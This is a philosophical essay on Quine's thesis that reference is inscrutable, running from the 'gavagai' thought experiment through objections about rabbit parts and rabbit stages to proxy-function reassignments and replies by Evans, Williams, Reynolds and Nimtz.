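# Quine's inscrutability of reference and the recovery of a speaker's intentions

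## Reference, speakers' intentions and the translator's task

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or things it stands for or is true of. The name "Boston" stands for one city, and the noun "rabbit" is true of every rabbit. The American philosopher and logician Willard Van Orman Quine (1908–2000) argued that nothing a speaker does or would do settles which objects the speaker's words refer to, and that no other fact settles it either. He called this thesis the inscrutability of reference. Some of his opponents reply that the intentions speakers communicate fix what their words refer to. Others think that a word's causal history, or natural divisions in the world, fix its reference.

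Quine set out his view mainly in three works. *Word and Object* (1960) introduced the thought experiment from which the argument starts. "Ontological Relativity" (1968) argued that the inscrutability of reference applies to one's own language as much as to a foreign one. *Pursuit of Truth* (1992), the revised edition of a short 1990 book, restated the position and corrected parts of it.

### What words refer to and what speakers refer to

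The remark about the rabbit raises three questions. What does the word "rabbit" refer to in English? What did the speaker mean to talk about when she used it? And how could a hearer find out either?

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the first two questions their usual vocabulary in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). Semantic reference is what the words stand for in the language being spoken. Speaker's reference is what a person means to talk about on a particular occasion. The lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan* describe one of his examples, in which the two differ. A passer-by sees Jones in the path of a car, mistakes him for Smith and shouts "Smith, get out of the way of that car!" Her word "Smith" refers to Smith, wherever he is, although she means to warn Jones.

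Ridley (2014), in *Travis on Reference, Speakers and Semantics*, summarises Kripke's view that an expression's semantic reference comes from its meaning and contributes to the sentence's truth conditions, while speaker's reference depends on the speaker's intention on that occasion. If the passer-by had said "Smith is standing in the road", she would have said something false, even though the man she had in mind was standing there.

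Kripke built on Paul Grice's distinction between what words mean and what a speaker means by them. When a burglar says "The cops are around the corner", his words mean only that the police are around the corner, but he may well mean that it is time to leave. This differs from the ambiguity of "bank", a word that itself has two meanings.

Quine's thesis primarily concerns semantic reference. It is less clear whether it also applies to speaker's reference, and Kripke's definition does not settle the question. He tentatively defined the speaker's referent as the object which the speaker wishes to talk about and believes to meet the conditions for being the semantic referent. This definition presupposes that there are such conditions, which Quine disputes. Anyone who appeals to intentions to answer Quine must therefore explain what it is to have rabbits in mind without relying on what "rabbit"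 refers to.

Smit (2018), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference*, adds a useful third notion that concerns the hearer. Public reference is the object that the cues available to everyone at the time indicate as the speaker's referent. A bystander who sees the car, the man and the direction of the shout will take the warning to be for the man in the road, whatever his name is. These cues can also mislead, for instance if a speaker looks at one person while thinking of another. They are evidence about what the speaker meant, and it takes a further argument to show that they are more than evidence.

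### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Philosophers call a choice between theories underdetermined when the evidence fits more than one of them, even though one of them may be true. Suppose boot prints cross a snowy garden. Two neighbours own boots of that make and size, and both deny having gone out. Once the snow melts, perhaps nobody will ever learn who made the prints. But someone did make them, and if it was one of the neighbours, the theory that names that neighbour is true.

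Lady Macbeth says in the play that she has nursed a child, but the play doesn't specify how many children she had. One director may imagine one child and another may imagine three, and every line fits both. No lost record would show one director to be right. The number of her children is indeterminate, meaning that no fact makes one of the rival answers the true one.

The verdict on Lady Macbeth assumes that only what Shakespeare wrote could make an answer right. Quine needs a similar premise about language. In *Pursuit of Truth* he holds that linguistic meaning contains nothing beyond what people can gather from one another's overt behaviour in observable circumstances. If he is right, and the behaviour fits several accounts of what "rabbit" refers to, then choosing between those accounts is like choosing between one child and three for Lady Macbeth. If he is wrong, the case is like that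 of the boot prints, and a speaker's words may refer to something definite that observers cannot establish.

Two complete scientific theories of the world might agree on every possible observation, and in that case Quine was prepared to believe that there are facts about reality that humans cannot detect. He thought there were no such hidden facts about translation, and that rival translations would remain possible even if everyone accepted the same theory of the physical world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his scepticism as constitutive and not epistemological, meaning that he denied there were further facts about meaning, rather than claiming that such facts are hard to know.

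The encyclopedia entry connects this with Quine's physicalism, the view that the physical facts either fix the facts about a subject or there are no such facts. The physical facts fix temperature, since anyone who knows the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas has nothing left to find out about its temperature. According to Quine, they do not fix reference, because the relevant physical facts are facts about how speakers are disposed to behave, and those do not single out one set of referents. A critic can accept physicalism and still object to counting only these dispositions as relevant, since brain states and the causal chains that connect a word with animals in a field are also physical. I think this restriction is the weakest step in the argument as stated so far, because physicalism alone gives no reason to leave such facts out.

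The name "inscrutability of reference" can mislead, because it suggests that there is a fact about what words refer to that we cannot discover. Quine later wrote that "indeterminacy of reference" would have been better. He also distinguished the thesis from the indeterminacy of translation, the stronger claim that two manuals for translating a language could both fit all of its speakers' behaviour and still give conflicting translations of whole sentences. The claim about reference is only that two translators may agree on what a whole sentence means and still disagree about what its words refer to.

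### The linguist without a dictionary

In Quine's thought experiment of radical translation, a linguist must translate a wholly unknown language using only its speakers' behaviour and surroundings. The language has no known relatives, and there is no dictionary or interpreter. Quine conceded in *Word and Object* that nobody does this in practice, since fieldworkers can usually find a chain of people who each know a little of the next language along. He chose the extreme case to show what the evidence can establish without the help of existing translations.

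A rabbit runs past and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess. Listening and taking notes will not get him much further. Suppose the language has one-word sentences for "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". When a speaker volunteers only one of them, the linguist cannot tell whether the speaker would also have accepted the other two. He has to say the words himself, in situations of his choosing, and see whether the speaker agrees.

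Quine's linguist must recognise a yes and a no, and gestures are unreliable guides. In Quine's example, he keeps hearing two replies, "Evet" and "Yok". He repeats the speaker's own remarks back to him and notes which reply usually follows, on the assumption that people tend to agree with what they have just said. He also tries each word as his own response to what the speaker says, and sees which one the speaker takes more calmly. This gives him a working hypothesis, which he can replace if everything afterwards goes badly.

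A yes is still not enough, because it may have nothing to do with the scene in front of the speaker. If the linguist's question happens to mean that someone is away tracking a giraffe, the speaker may say yes to it all day, whatever he is looking at. What the linguist wants is the set of stimulations that bring about the yes. Quine's definition captures this with a pair of questions. Let S be a sentence and σ a stimulation. Then σ belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of S, for a given speaker at a given time, if and only if there is another stimulation σ′ such that

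- given σ′ and then asked S, the speaker would dissent, and
- given σ next and then asked S again, the speaker would assent.

Exchanging "assent" and "dissent" in the definition of affirmative stimulus meaning gives the negative stimulus meaning. The stimulus meaning of a sentence S is the two classes together. The definition also needs a limit, which Quine called the modulus, on how long a single stimulation may last.

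Stimulations here are patterns of light reaching the eye, and their counterparts for the other senses, rather than objects such as rabbits. A good fake rabbit produces the same pattern as a real one and would prompt the same yes, while a real rabbit in poor light might not prompt a yes at all. The definition therefore lets us describe the speaker's responses without first deciding what objects, if any, he is talking about.

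### Observation sentences

Stimulus meaning works much better for some sentences than for others. Speakers have to look again each time they are asked an occasion sentence, such as "It's raining", but can give the same answer to a standing sentence, such as "Rabbits are animals", whatever is in view. Background knowledge interferes even with occasion sentences. Quine imagines a local fly that keeps company with rabbits. Speakers who know this may say yes to "Gavagai" when they see the fly and a movement in the grass, while the linguist would not yet say "Rabbit". The interference is far greater with "Bachelor". Seeing a man's face prompts a yes only from people who know something about his marital history, so the stimulus meaning varies greatly from one speaker to the next.

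Observation sentences, which speakers accept or reject according to what is in view, lie at the other end of the scale. "There's a rabbit" is one example, and "Red" is an even purer one. In 1960 Quine measured how observational an occasion sentence is by how closely its stimulus meanings agree across the community.

That measure ran into trouble because Quine came to define a stimulation as the firing of a particular set of a person's sensory receptors, and no two people share any receptors. In *Pursuit of Truth* he therefore gave up the idea that linguist and informant share a stimulus meaning. He redefined an observation sentence as one on which competent speakers agree outright when they witness the occasion. The linguist judges what the other person can see by imagining himself in that person's place, and tests his translation by whether conversation goes smoothly. Quine's former student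 Donald Davidson had suggested locating the stimulus in the nearest shared cause of the two people's behaviour, which might be the rabbit itself. Quine declined because he wanted to trace the path of evidence from the senses to science, but his own revision made his account depend less on comparing two nervous systems.

Quine still thought the translation of "Gavagai" as a complete sentence was firm. The difficulty begins when the linguist treats "gavagai" as a word that can appear in other sentences, because whenever a rabbit is visible, so are parts of it, and the word could refer to either. He must divide longer utterances into words and match these with English words by making guesses, which Quine called analytical hypotheses. He can check these guesses only through the sentence translations they produce.

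### Why start from a translator?

Quine accepts the seemingly artificial restriction on the linguist's evidence because the speaker never had any better evidence. A child learns a first language by observing what other people say and when they say it, and by having its own attempts encouraged or corrected. A parent can approve the child's "Red" because the parent can see the red thing too. The restriction also suits Quine's general outlook. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, he held philosophy to the standards of science, where researchers look for evidence that several observers can check together.

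The linguist Noam Chomsky, in *Quine's Empirical Assumptions*, took the account of learning in *Word and Object* to be a factual claim, and a narrowly Humean one, on which a person's knowledge of language is a network of sentences associated with one another and with stimuli. Read that way, the account could be false. But Quine's argument requires only the weaker claim that the evidence children learn language from is public. This allows that children may bring a good deal to the task, and Quine himself traced our first grasp of bodies to innate standards of similarity.

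But even that claim is about evidence, while the conclusion is about what meaning consists in. A doctor may learn of a fracture only from an X-ray, but the fracture itself is a break in the bone. Quine answers that language is different, because a person whose use of words passes every public check has mastered the language, whatever goes on in their mind between checks. His opponents can grant this about mastery and still hold that a speaker who says "That's a rabbit" has something definite in mind.

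The same questions now arise about language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A language model can write "That's a rabbit" where a competent speaker would, although it learned the word "rabbit" largely from text and not from encounters with rabbits. We can ask what the model's word refers to, whether the model intends to talk about anything, and whether we could find out from its text or its internal states.

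## The rabbit example and the questions meant to settle it

Quine's linguist still needs to know which things the noun "gavagai" is true of to write his dictionary entry. Rabbits are the obvious choice, but other choices fit the same evidence. Whether those choices still fit depends on the answers to more searching questions.

### Rabbits, parts and stages

Philosophers have mostly discussed two of the rivals. An undetached rabbit part is an ear, a foot or any other portion of a rabbit that is still attached to the animal. It must be attached because otherwise "gavagai" would apply to a rabbit's foot on a key ring, even with no rabbit present. A rabbit stage is a brief segment of a rabbit's life, roughly as a frame is a brief segment of a film.

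A rabbit is distinct from its parts and stages in these senses, since it weighs more than its foot and lasts longer than a moment. But wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts and a current rabbit stage, and vice versa. A speaker will therefore say yes to "Gavagai" in the same scenes whichever of them the word refers to. Pointing doesn't help either, because a linguist who puts his finger on an ear is pointing at a part, the rabbit and the rabbit's present stage all at once.

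Quine also suggested that "gavagai" might name a single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, or rabbithood, an abstract property found wherever there is a rabbit. Either reading makes the word a name rather than a general noun, so the speakers' answers don't even settle what sort of word it is. A linguist who translates it as "rabbit" assumes that the speakers, like him, have a short word for whole rabbits and none for their parts or stages. That may be a sensible guess, since young children seem to prefer whole objects when they learn nouns, but he has not yet tested it.

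### "Is this the same gavagai as that?"

The obvious test is for the linguist to touch a rabbit's ear, then its foot, and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" The speaker says yes. An ear and a foot are different parts of one rabbit, so it seems "gavagai" must refer to the rabbit.

However, the linguist asked his question in the local language, so he had to decide that some local phrase means "is the same as". A second translator might take that phrase to mean "is part of the same rabbit as". On her translation, the linguist asked whether this rabbit part is part of the same rabbit as that one, and yes is again the right answer. If he touches the ears of two different rabbits, the speaker will say no, which is right on both translations.

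A translator can make a similar adjustment for rabbit stages. Suppose the linguist points at a rabbit in the morning and again in the afternoon, and the speaker says that it is the same gavagai. Quine's rival translator takes the words for "is the same" to mean "are stages of the same animal", so the answer fits the view that gavagais are stages. Counting doesn't settle the question either. If the speaker says that there is one gavagai in the hutch, the translator who favours parts can interpret the local number words so that parts of the same rabbit count as one.

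These adjustments work because speakers accept or reject whole sentences. A change in the translation of one word can therefore be offset by a change in the translation of another, just as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 give the same product. Quine thought that the expressions that can be adjusted in this way formed a connected group, which in English includes "same", the articles and pronouns, the plural ending and the "is" in "this is a rabbit". The linguist cannot establish what any of them means without first making assumptions about the others.

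Quine accepted that an animal's conditioned responses reveal which stimulations it finds alike. But the linguist wanted to know whether he had pointed twice at one thing, and likeness doesn't settle that. An ear and a foot of the same rabbit hardly resemble each other, while two different rabbits may look exactly alike. The answer depends on what he is counting, such as rabbits or parts of rabbits.

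The whole argument can now be set out in four steps.

1. The facts that could settle what "gavagai" refers to are facts about which sentences speakers would accept or reject, and in what circumstances.
2. Rabbits, undetached rabbit parts and rabbit stages are present in the same circumstances, so the responses to "Gavagai" alone fit all three.
3. Questions that use further words cannot separate them, because a translator can always offset one change with another.
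4. So no fact settles which of them "gavagai" refers to.

Those who think that intentions or causes fix reference reject the first step. The third step can fail even if the first is correct, and Quine gave it less support than it needs. He wrote that both translations could "doubtless" be extended to cover everything the speakers were disposed to say. He didn't produce an example, because that would have required translating an entire language a second time.

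### A brown rabbit with one white foot

Logic gives a reason to doubt that the offsetting can always continue. The relation of being part of the same rabbit does behave like identity in some respects. Every part bears it to itself. If the ear bears it to the foot, the foot bears it to the ear, and if the foot also bears it to the tail, then so does the ear. But identity has a further property:

- if a is the same thing as b, then whatever is true of a is true of b.

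One part of a rabbit may be white and another brown. Yet speakers reason that if this gavagai is white, and is the same gavagai they saw earlier, then the earlier one was white. A translator who changes the translation of "same" must therefore also change the translation of every other word that could be true of one part of a rabbit and false of another.

The English philosopher Gareth Evans tried to show in "Identity and Predication" (1975) that such changes fail. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, presented Evans's objection to the parts reading as a choice between three unsatisfactory translations of the word for "white". A brown rabbit with one white foot is a good test because speakers will not call it a white gavagai.

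Suppose first that the word is true of all white things. The white foot is both a white thing and an undetached rabbit part, so the brown rabbit's presence makes "There's a white gavagai" true. The translator might instead say that the word is true of the parts of white rabbits. This gives the right answer for the brown rabbit but the wrong one for a white house, which isn't part of a white rabbit. She might then widen the rule to cover the parts of any white thing. This gives the right answer for the house, but the toes of the white foot are parts of a white thing, so the brown rabbit's presence makes the sentence true again.

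Suppose the linguist asks, with only the brown rabbit in view, whether some gavagai is white and some gavagai is not. Speakers will say no, since there is one gavagai and it isn't white. But if gavagais are rabbit parts and "white" is true of white things, the answer should be yes. On Quine's view, the linguist can't resolve this conflict by changing her translation of "not" or "and". He held that she can identify negation from behaviour alone, as whatever turns a sentence that speakers accept into one that they reject, and the reverse. He said much the same of "and" when it joins two sentences. She therefore has to change her translation of "white".

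Williams found a translation of "white" that passes all of Evans's tests. He supposed that "rabbit" is true of the smallest parts of rabbits, which he called dots, and he introduced a relation between a dot and its counterparts. When the conversation is about rabbits, a dot's counterparts are the other dots in the same rabbit. When the conversation is about feet, they are the other dots in the same foot. The rule for "white" is then:

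- "white" is true of a dot if and only if the dot and its counterparts, taken together, have a white outer surface.

Whether "white" is true of a dot in the brown rabbit's white foot depends on the phrase in which "white" appears. In "white gavagai", "gavagai" makes the whole rabbit relevant, and "white" is false of the dot because the rabbit's surface is mostly brown. "White" is true of the same dot in "white foot", where only the foot is relevant. A white house counts as white for a similar reason. The rule also restores the missing property of identity, because "white" is now either true of all the dots in a rabbit or false of all of them when the speaker is talking about rabbits.

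The drawback is that "white" is no longer true of a fixed range of things. Some English words already behave like this. A small elephant is not a small animal, but "small" is still meaningful. On the dot reading, however, almost every descriptive word would depend on context in a comparable way, including many that seem not to on the ordinary reading.

### Rabbits and ears

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor developed a related objection in *The Elm and the Expert* (1993). As Williams reports it, Fodor considered a language with words for rabbits and ears. No speaker would agree that something is both a rabbit and an ear. But if "rabbit" is true of undetached rabbit parts and "ear" is true of undetached parts of ears, then both words are true of a rabbit's ear.

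This is harder to deal with than Evans's case, where the translator could give "white" a flexible rule and leave the nouns unchanged. Here there are only nouns, and she can hardly exclude all rabbit parts from the things "ear" is true of, since a rabbit's ear is made of them.

Fodor stated the objection with the conjunction "A is an ear and A is a rabbit". With an ear in full view, speakers will accept the one-word sentences "Ear" and "Gavagai", so they will also accept the two joined by "and". They object only when both words have to be true of a single thing, which the repeated "A" in Fodor's sentence requires. But Quine thought a translator could reinterpret repeated subjects and pronouns, so his account of "and" doesn't by itself settle the matter in Fodor's favour.

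One possible reply is to retranslate the combination, so that the local construction for "is both an F and a G" means "is part of an F that is also a G". No rabbit is an ear, so nothing satisfies the combination of "rabbit" and "ear" on this translation either. The same rule works for colour, because a white gavagai is then part of a white rabbit.

But then the combination relies on whole rabbits and whole ears, and it is doubtful that "gavagai" still refers simply to parts. Williams has a similar doubt about the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's claim that versions of the stage and dot theories assign the same meanings to whole sentences as the ordinary theory does. Williams replied that in these versions the nouns may refer to sets of stages or sets of parts. If so, Schwarz's proposal would be a poor defence of the parts reading, but it would not help Quine's opponents much either, because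 a set of rabbit parts isn't a rabbit. Exchanging each rabbit for the set of its parts is close to what Quine did more generally with proxy functions, which replace every object with another according to a one-to-one rule.

Williams tried a different reply, in which the nouns also depend on context. A dot satisfies "rabbit" if it and its counterparts make up a rabbit. When its counterparts are the other dots in an ear, all the dots together make up an ear, so the dot satisfies "ear" and not "rabbit". Fodor's sentence is false as long as the same counterpart relation applies throughout.

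It is not clear why only one relation should apply, since "rabbit" was supposed to make one relation relevant and "ear" another, and Fodor's sentence contains both words. Williams describes someone who tugs the white ear of a mostly black rabbit and says that this is a white ear, but it is also a mostly black rabbit. Most hearers would take the remark as a play on words, in which "this" and "it" refer to different things. On the dot reading, the remark is literally true of one thing. Williams concludes that the dot reading works for much of the language but gives the wrong results in some ordinary cases.

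That is a real loss for Quine, because undetached parts were among his main examples. It doesn't show that no better offset exists, and Evans admitted at the end of his paper that he couldn't guarantee every possible proposal would fail. But a defender of the parts reading now has to produce the better translation, not just say that one is "doubtless" possible.

### Rabbit stages

The stage reading is in a stronger position, but Evans objected that it could not account for tense. Suppose a rabbit ran this morning and is sitting still now. A momentary stage that exists now did not exist this morning, so it seems it cannot have been running then. The translator might reply that "running" is true of every stage of a rabbit if it is true of any, but then the rabbit is also running now.

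Williams answers this with the counterparts of a stage, which are the other stages of the same rabbit. The rule for a sentence about another time is:

- "At time t, this gavagai is running" is true if and only if the present stage has a counterpart that exists at t and is running.

The present stage is sitting still, and its counterpart from this morning was running, so "This gavagai was running" and "This gavagai is sitting still" are both true.

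Evans also argued that a defender of stages might have to accept "A rabbit was running" when the rabbit no longer exists. Mark Richard and Crispin Wright answered him in separate papers in 1997. Williams explains that they in effect distinguished two meanings of the sentence. It can mean that there used to be a rabbit which was then running, and this remains true after the rabbit has died. Or it can mean that some rabbit existing now was running earlier, which requires a present stage with a running counterpart. The stage reading gives the correct answer for each meaning.

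Counting causes trouble again, because a hutch that holds one rabbit all Tuesday holds infinitely many momentary stages. As with "same", the translator solves this by counting two stages as one gavagai if they are counterparts. Williams tests this on a hutch that holds one rabbit, Flopsy, early on Tuesday and another, Mopsy, later that day, after Flopsy is destroyed. On Wednesday, "There were two rabbits in the hutch on Tuesday" should be true. Flopsy's stages are not counterparts of Mopsy's, so the count is two.

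Activities that take time are harder to account for. If John read *War and Peace* yesterday, there was no instant at which he read the whole book. Finishing it at some instant yesterday would not be enough, since he might have read only the last page that day. Williams deals with this by distinguishing two sorts of predicate. Predicates like "read *War and Peace*" are true of a stage relative to a stretch of time, while "is a rabbit" is true of a stage without that qualification.

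Fodor's objection has no equally damaging counterpart for the stage view, at least among the cases Williams considers. One of these is a lump of clay that is millions of years old and that a sculptor made into a statue 35 years ago. On the stage view, the lump's present stage is also the statue's present stage, so something is both a statue and a lump of clay. This sounds perfectly acceptable, unlike the claim that something is both a rabbit and an ear.

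The ages of the statue and the clay are more awkward, because the same stage has to be both 35 years old and millions of years old. Theodore Sider, who defends the view that ordinary objects are stages, had already allowed that a stage has different counterparts depending on whether we speak of it as a statue or as clay. Williams applies the same idea to words for age. He grants that, in an unusual context, something could then truly be called both exactly 35 years old and millions of years old. He thinks this is tolerable, since the sentence sounds acceptable once someone adds "as a statue" to the first age and "as a lump of clay" to the second.

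Williams worked out these rules for a fragment of English and didn't prove that they agree with the ordinary reading on every sentence, so a speaker might yet say something on which the two differ. Some philosophers also deny that rabbit stages exist, because they hold that a rabbit is wholly present at each moment of its life and has no temporal parts. But if the minutes of a rabbit's history exist, a translator can construct the stage reading from them. To block that reading, these philosophers would have to deny that the minutes exist too.

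### Does complexity count against a translation?

The parts reading requires rules that the ordinary reading does not. It needs a relation between the parts of an object, and most descriptive words must apply to different things depending on the noun they accompany. It is much less obvious that the stage reading is more complex than the ordinary one.

Williams compares the stage reading with a theory on which "rabbit" refers to a rabbit's whole life, extended in time, which is how Quine thought of rabbits. That theory also has to distinguish two sorts of predicate. "Is a rabbit" is true of the whole life, while "is running" is true of a rabbit at a given time because its stage at that time is running. The stage reading starts with a single rule for both, but has to add a relation between stages and then, for activities that take time, a distinction of its own. Someone could reasonably prefer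 either theory for its simplicity.

Even a clearly simpler translation might only be more convenient. Quine expected linguists to prefer simple translations and allowed them to tolerate a few poor matches with the evidence for the sake of a neater system, but he didn't think this made the simpler translation true. According to Williams, Evans treated simplicity as a constraint on any theory of meaning, and seems to have drawn from it the principle that nouns refer to the things whose boundaries in space and time matter to speakers. The boundaries of whole rabbits matter to people who use the phrase "white rabbit", since they have to consider the animal's coat as a whole.

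A preference for simple answers cannot establish that words have definite referents. Simplicity is often a reason to believe a scientific theory. An astronomer who finds that an ellipse and a complicated system of circles both fit her observations of a planet will usually believe that the planet moves in an ellipse, but she already assumes that it follows some definite path.

Evans's side can reply that a theory of meaning should explain how people understand combinations of words they have never heard. There is presumably some fact about how they do this, and a simpler theory may be a better guide to it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks simplicity is only a matter of convenience. It might show, for example, that people judge whether a rabbit is white by relying on a brain process that tracks whole animals.

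However, both translations are compatible with that process. On the ordinary reading it helps people recognise the things that "gavagai" refers to, while on the parts reading it helps them group the parts relevant to "white". To infer the word's reference from the process, Evans's side needs a further premise, such as David Lewis's view that reference favours natural classes of things. With such a premise, the complexity of the parts reading would be evidence against that reading. The premise would be much less useful against the stage reading, which is about as simple as the theory it competes with.

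## Quine's general argument from reassigning every object

A translator who takes "gavagai" to refer to parts or stages of rabbits needs special rules for "same", for number words and for words such as "white", and a critic can look for sentences on which those rules fail. Quine later relied on a different method, which uses a single rule to change what every name and descriptive word refers to, all at once, and leaves "same", "not" and "something" as they were. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, observes that Evans's and Fodor's criticisms don't affect this method, and thinks this explains why Quine all but dropped his original argument.

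### Giving every object a stand-in

The method uses a proxy function, which is a one-to-one rule f that gives every object x a stand-in, f(x). "One-to-one" means that different objects always have different stand-ins. We can then replace the ordinary assignment of objects to words with a new one:

- If a name ordinarily refers to x, it now refers to f(x).
- A predicate such as "is brown" is now true of f(x) exactly when it was ordinarily true of x.
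- A two-place predicate such as "chases" now holds between f(x) and f(y) exactly when it ordinarily held between x and y.

In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine stated the rule only for predicates, because he thought logicians could rewrite any name as a predicate true of just one thing. The version with names gives the same results and is easier to follow.

Suppose a world contains only a cat called Tabitha, a dog called Rex and a mouse called Pip. Rex and Pip are brown, Tabitha is grey, and Rex chases the other two. Let Rex stand in for Tabitha, Pip for Rex, and Tabitha for Pip.

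| Word | Ordinary assignment | New assignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Tabitha" | the cat | the dog |
| "Rex" | the dog | the mouse |
| "Pip" | the mouse | the cat |
| "is brown" | the dog, the mouse | the mouse, the cat |
| "chases" | the dog to the cat, the dog to the mouse | the mouse to the dog, the mouse to the cat |

"Rex is brown" is true on the ordinary assignment because "Rex" refers to the dog and "is brown" is true of the dog. On the new assignment "Rex" refers to the mouse and "is brown" is true of the mouse, so the sentence is still true. "Tabitha chases Rex" is false on the ordinary assignment because the cat doesn't chase the dog. It is still false on the new assignment because "chases", as reassigned, doesn't hold between the dog and the mouse, in that order.

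On the new assignment, "chases" stands for a relation that holds between the mouse and the dog because the dog chases the cat. The relation isn't chasing, since the mouse isn't running after anyone.

The two assignments agree on longer sentences too. If "Rex is brown" keeps its truth value, so does "Rex is not brown", and the same goes for sentences joined by "and". "Something is brown" is true on the new assignment if something is the stand-in for a brown thing, and every brown thing has a stand-in. The function has to be one-to-one because if the cat and the dog had the same stand-in, the false identity sentence "Rex is Tabitha" would become true. Nimtz notes that undetached rabbit parts cannot serve as stand-ins in this way, because each rabbit has many of them.

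We could have chosen the stand-ins differently. The cat's stand-in can be any of the three animals, the dog's can be either of the remaining two, and the mouse's must be the last one, so there are 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible assignments. One is the ordinary assignment, in which each animal is its own stand-in. All six make the same sentences true. With ten named animals, there would be 10! = 3,628,800 assignments.

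### The cat and the rest of the universe

Stand-ins need not be the same sort of thing as the originals. Quine's example replaces each body with its cosmic complement, which is the whole universe minus that body. "Tabitha" then refers to the universe minus the cat. Different bodies have different complements, so the rule is one-to-one. "Tabitha is asleep" remains true when the cat is asleep, because "is asleep" is now true of the complements of sleeping things.

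Under the new assignment, "Tabitha" refers to everything except the cat, and "the universe minus Tabitha" refers to the cat. Because these are different things, the sentence "Tabitha is not the universe minus Tabitha" is still true. Quine and anyone who uses the new assignment therefore agree that Tabitha isn't the rest of the universe, so this fact is no objection to the reassignment.

Sentences that report what a speaker sees also keep their connection with what reaches her senses. On the new assignment, "There's a rabbit" is true when the complement of some rabbit is the complement of something in view, which happens exactly when a rabbit is in view. The speaker learned to say yes to the whole sentence when certain patterns of light reached her eyes. The stimulation "remains as rabbity as ever", as Quine put it, because reinterpreting the word "rabbit" doesn't change the light, her eyes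 or her habits.

Nimtz adds that the function must apply in every possible situation, so that in each one a word is true of the stand-ins for whatever it is ordinarily true of there. An assignment that matches the ordinary one only today is not enough, since people accept "It's raining" on some days and reject it on others. Hilary Putnam's related argument used this stronger version, which preserves the conditions under which each sentence would be true as well as its actual truth value.

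The result seems less strange given Quine's explanation of why we talk about objects at all. Consider the claim that if a cat eats spoiled fish and sickens, then she will avoid fish from then on. The cat that avoids fish has to be the cat that fell ill, so we can't treat the claim as a link between two separate reports, one about eating and one about avoiding. We talk about a lasting object to tie the two parts together. Referring to a cosmic complement does this just as well, provided that we refer to the same complement in both parts.

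Quine also cited a more drastic result from mathematical logic, a strengthened form of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. It applies to theories that can be written in standard logical notation, without names and with a finite list of axioms. Any such theory can be reinterpreted so that it is only about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and all its truths remain true. But the theorem doesn't pair each of the old objects with a number of its own, and Quine thought people could never have arrived at science by thinking about numbers in this way. He also called exchanging objects for their complements gratuitous, and claimed only that it was possible.

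### Do reassignments really leave speech unchanged?

Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, denied that the new assignments fit speakers' behaviour as well as the ordinary one. In his example, Mount Everest stands in for London, the moon for Everest, London for the moon, and everything else for itself. Anyone spelling out what "London is foggy" means on this assignment has to say something like "The stand-in for London is the stand-in for something foggy".

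Suppose a woman in foggy London finds convincing but misleading evidence that Mount Everest has never existed. She will still accept "London is foggy" but not the longer sentence, because she now believes that London has no stand-in. So different stimulations prompt her to accept the two sentences, and the longer one is a worse translation. Reynolds points out that we can't avoid this problem by choosing a function that gives both sentences the same truth value in every possible world, since people can still have misleading evidence about the actual world.

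One could add that London is its own stand-in if Everest doesn't exist. Reynolds replies that the longer sentence would still imply that London has a stand-in, which nobody infers from "London is foggy".

A Quinean can answer that the longer sentence belongs to the theorist who describes the assignment, and that the woman in London need never hear it. Quine left the speaker's sentences as they were, "letter for letter", so she still responds to "London is foggy" as she did before. Reynolds strengthens this answer by granting that the mismatch in inferences would occur even if every object were its own stand-in. "London" would then refer to London, yet the longer sentence would still license the extra inferences. His test therefore detects a difference in wording, which need not be a difference in reference.

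Reynolds replies that Quine's argument was supposed to rely on translation. The argument treats rival assignments as equally good because they lead to equally good translations, and Reynolds denies that these translations are equally good. That is a fair criticism of anyone who offers the longer sentence as a translation of "London is foggy". But a Quinean can leave translation out and argue directly from what speakers are disposed to say, which stays the same whichever assignment the theorist prefers.

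Nimtz thinks that these dispositions themselves exclude most of the assignments. Some remarks depend on the speaker's immediate surroundings. A change in the weather will stop someone from saying "It's raining", but no such change will stop her from saying that tigers are carnivores. Nimtz argues that if our words referred only to numbers, no remark would depend on the surroundings in this way, so numbers cannot be the stand-ins. He excludes cosmic complements because the complement of a tiger is never in the situation the tiger is in.

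Nimtz next argues that the stand-in must be in the part of the scene the speaker is responding to, such as the part that makes a hiker shout "A tiger!" and run. He also argues that the stand-ins for tigers must all be of one kind, which excludes using one tiger's nose and another tiger's whisker, and that they must be able to cause things, which excludes a tiger's centre of gravity. The only stand-ins he finds that might pass every test are a tiger's surface and its texture. At worst, then, "tiger" refers to tigers or to their surfaces or textures, and its reference is slightly indeterminate.

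Quine could accept everything Nimtz says about the hiker. The hiker shouts because of what is happening in one part of the scene, and he would still shout if "tiger" referred to complements, because reassigning the word doesn't change what causes him to shout. To exclude the complements, Nimtz has to assume that a word refers to something in the part of the scene that speakers respond to. This assumption is plausible, but it is a theory of how behaviour fixes reference, and the behaviour doesn't establish it. Nimtz could reply that anyone who thinks behaviour determines reference must accept some assumption of this kind. That may well persuade a critic of Quine, but Quine can say that no such assumption is correct, which is why he thinks reference is indeterminate.

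Even with the assumption, one of Quine's other stand-ins is hard to exclude. He sometimes replaced a body with the region of space and time it occupies throughout its existence. A tiger's region is exactly where the tiger is, and the regions of all tigers are of one kind. Only the causal test could exclude these regions, and whether it does depends on whether a region, as opposed to what fills it, can cause anything.

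### From no evidence to no fact

If the reassignments fit everything that speakers are disposed to say, we cannot tell from their behaviour which assignment is correct. Quine concludes that none is uniquely correct. This conclusion requires the same premise as the argument about rabbit parts, that only facts about speakers' linguistic behaviour determine what their words refer to.

This premise is Quine's behaviourism about language, and proxy functions don't support it. When critics said that his views on translation followed from his behaviourism, he agreed. He thought psychologists could choose whether to be behaviourists, but that "in linguistics one has no choice".

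Pagin (1995) reads Quine as inferring a conclusion about what there is from a premise about knowledge. If Pagin is right, the conclusion does not follow from that premise alone, because there may be more to meaning than the public evidence for it.

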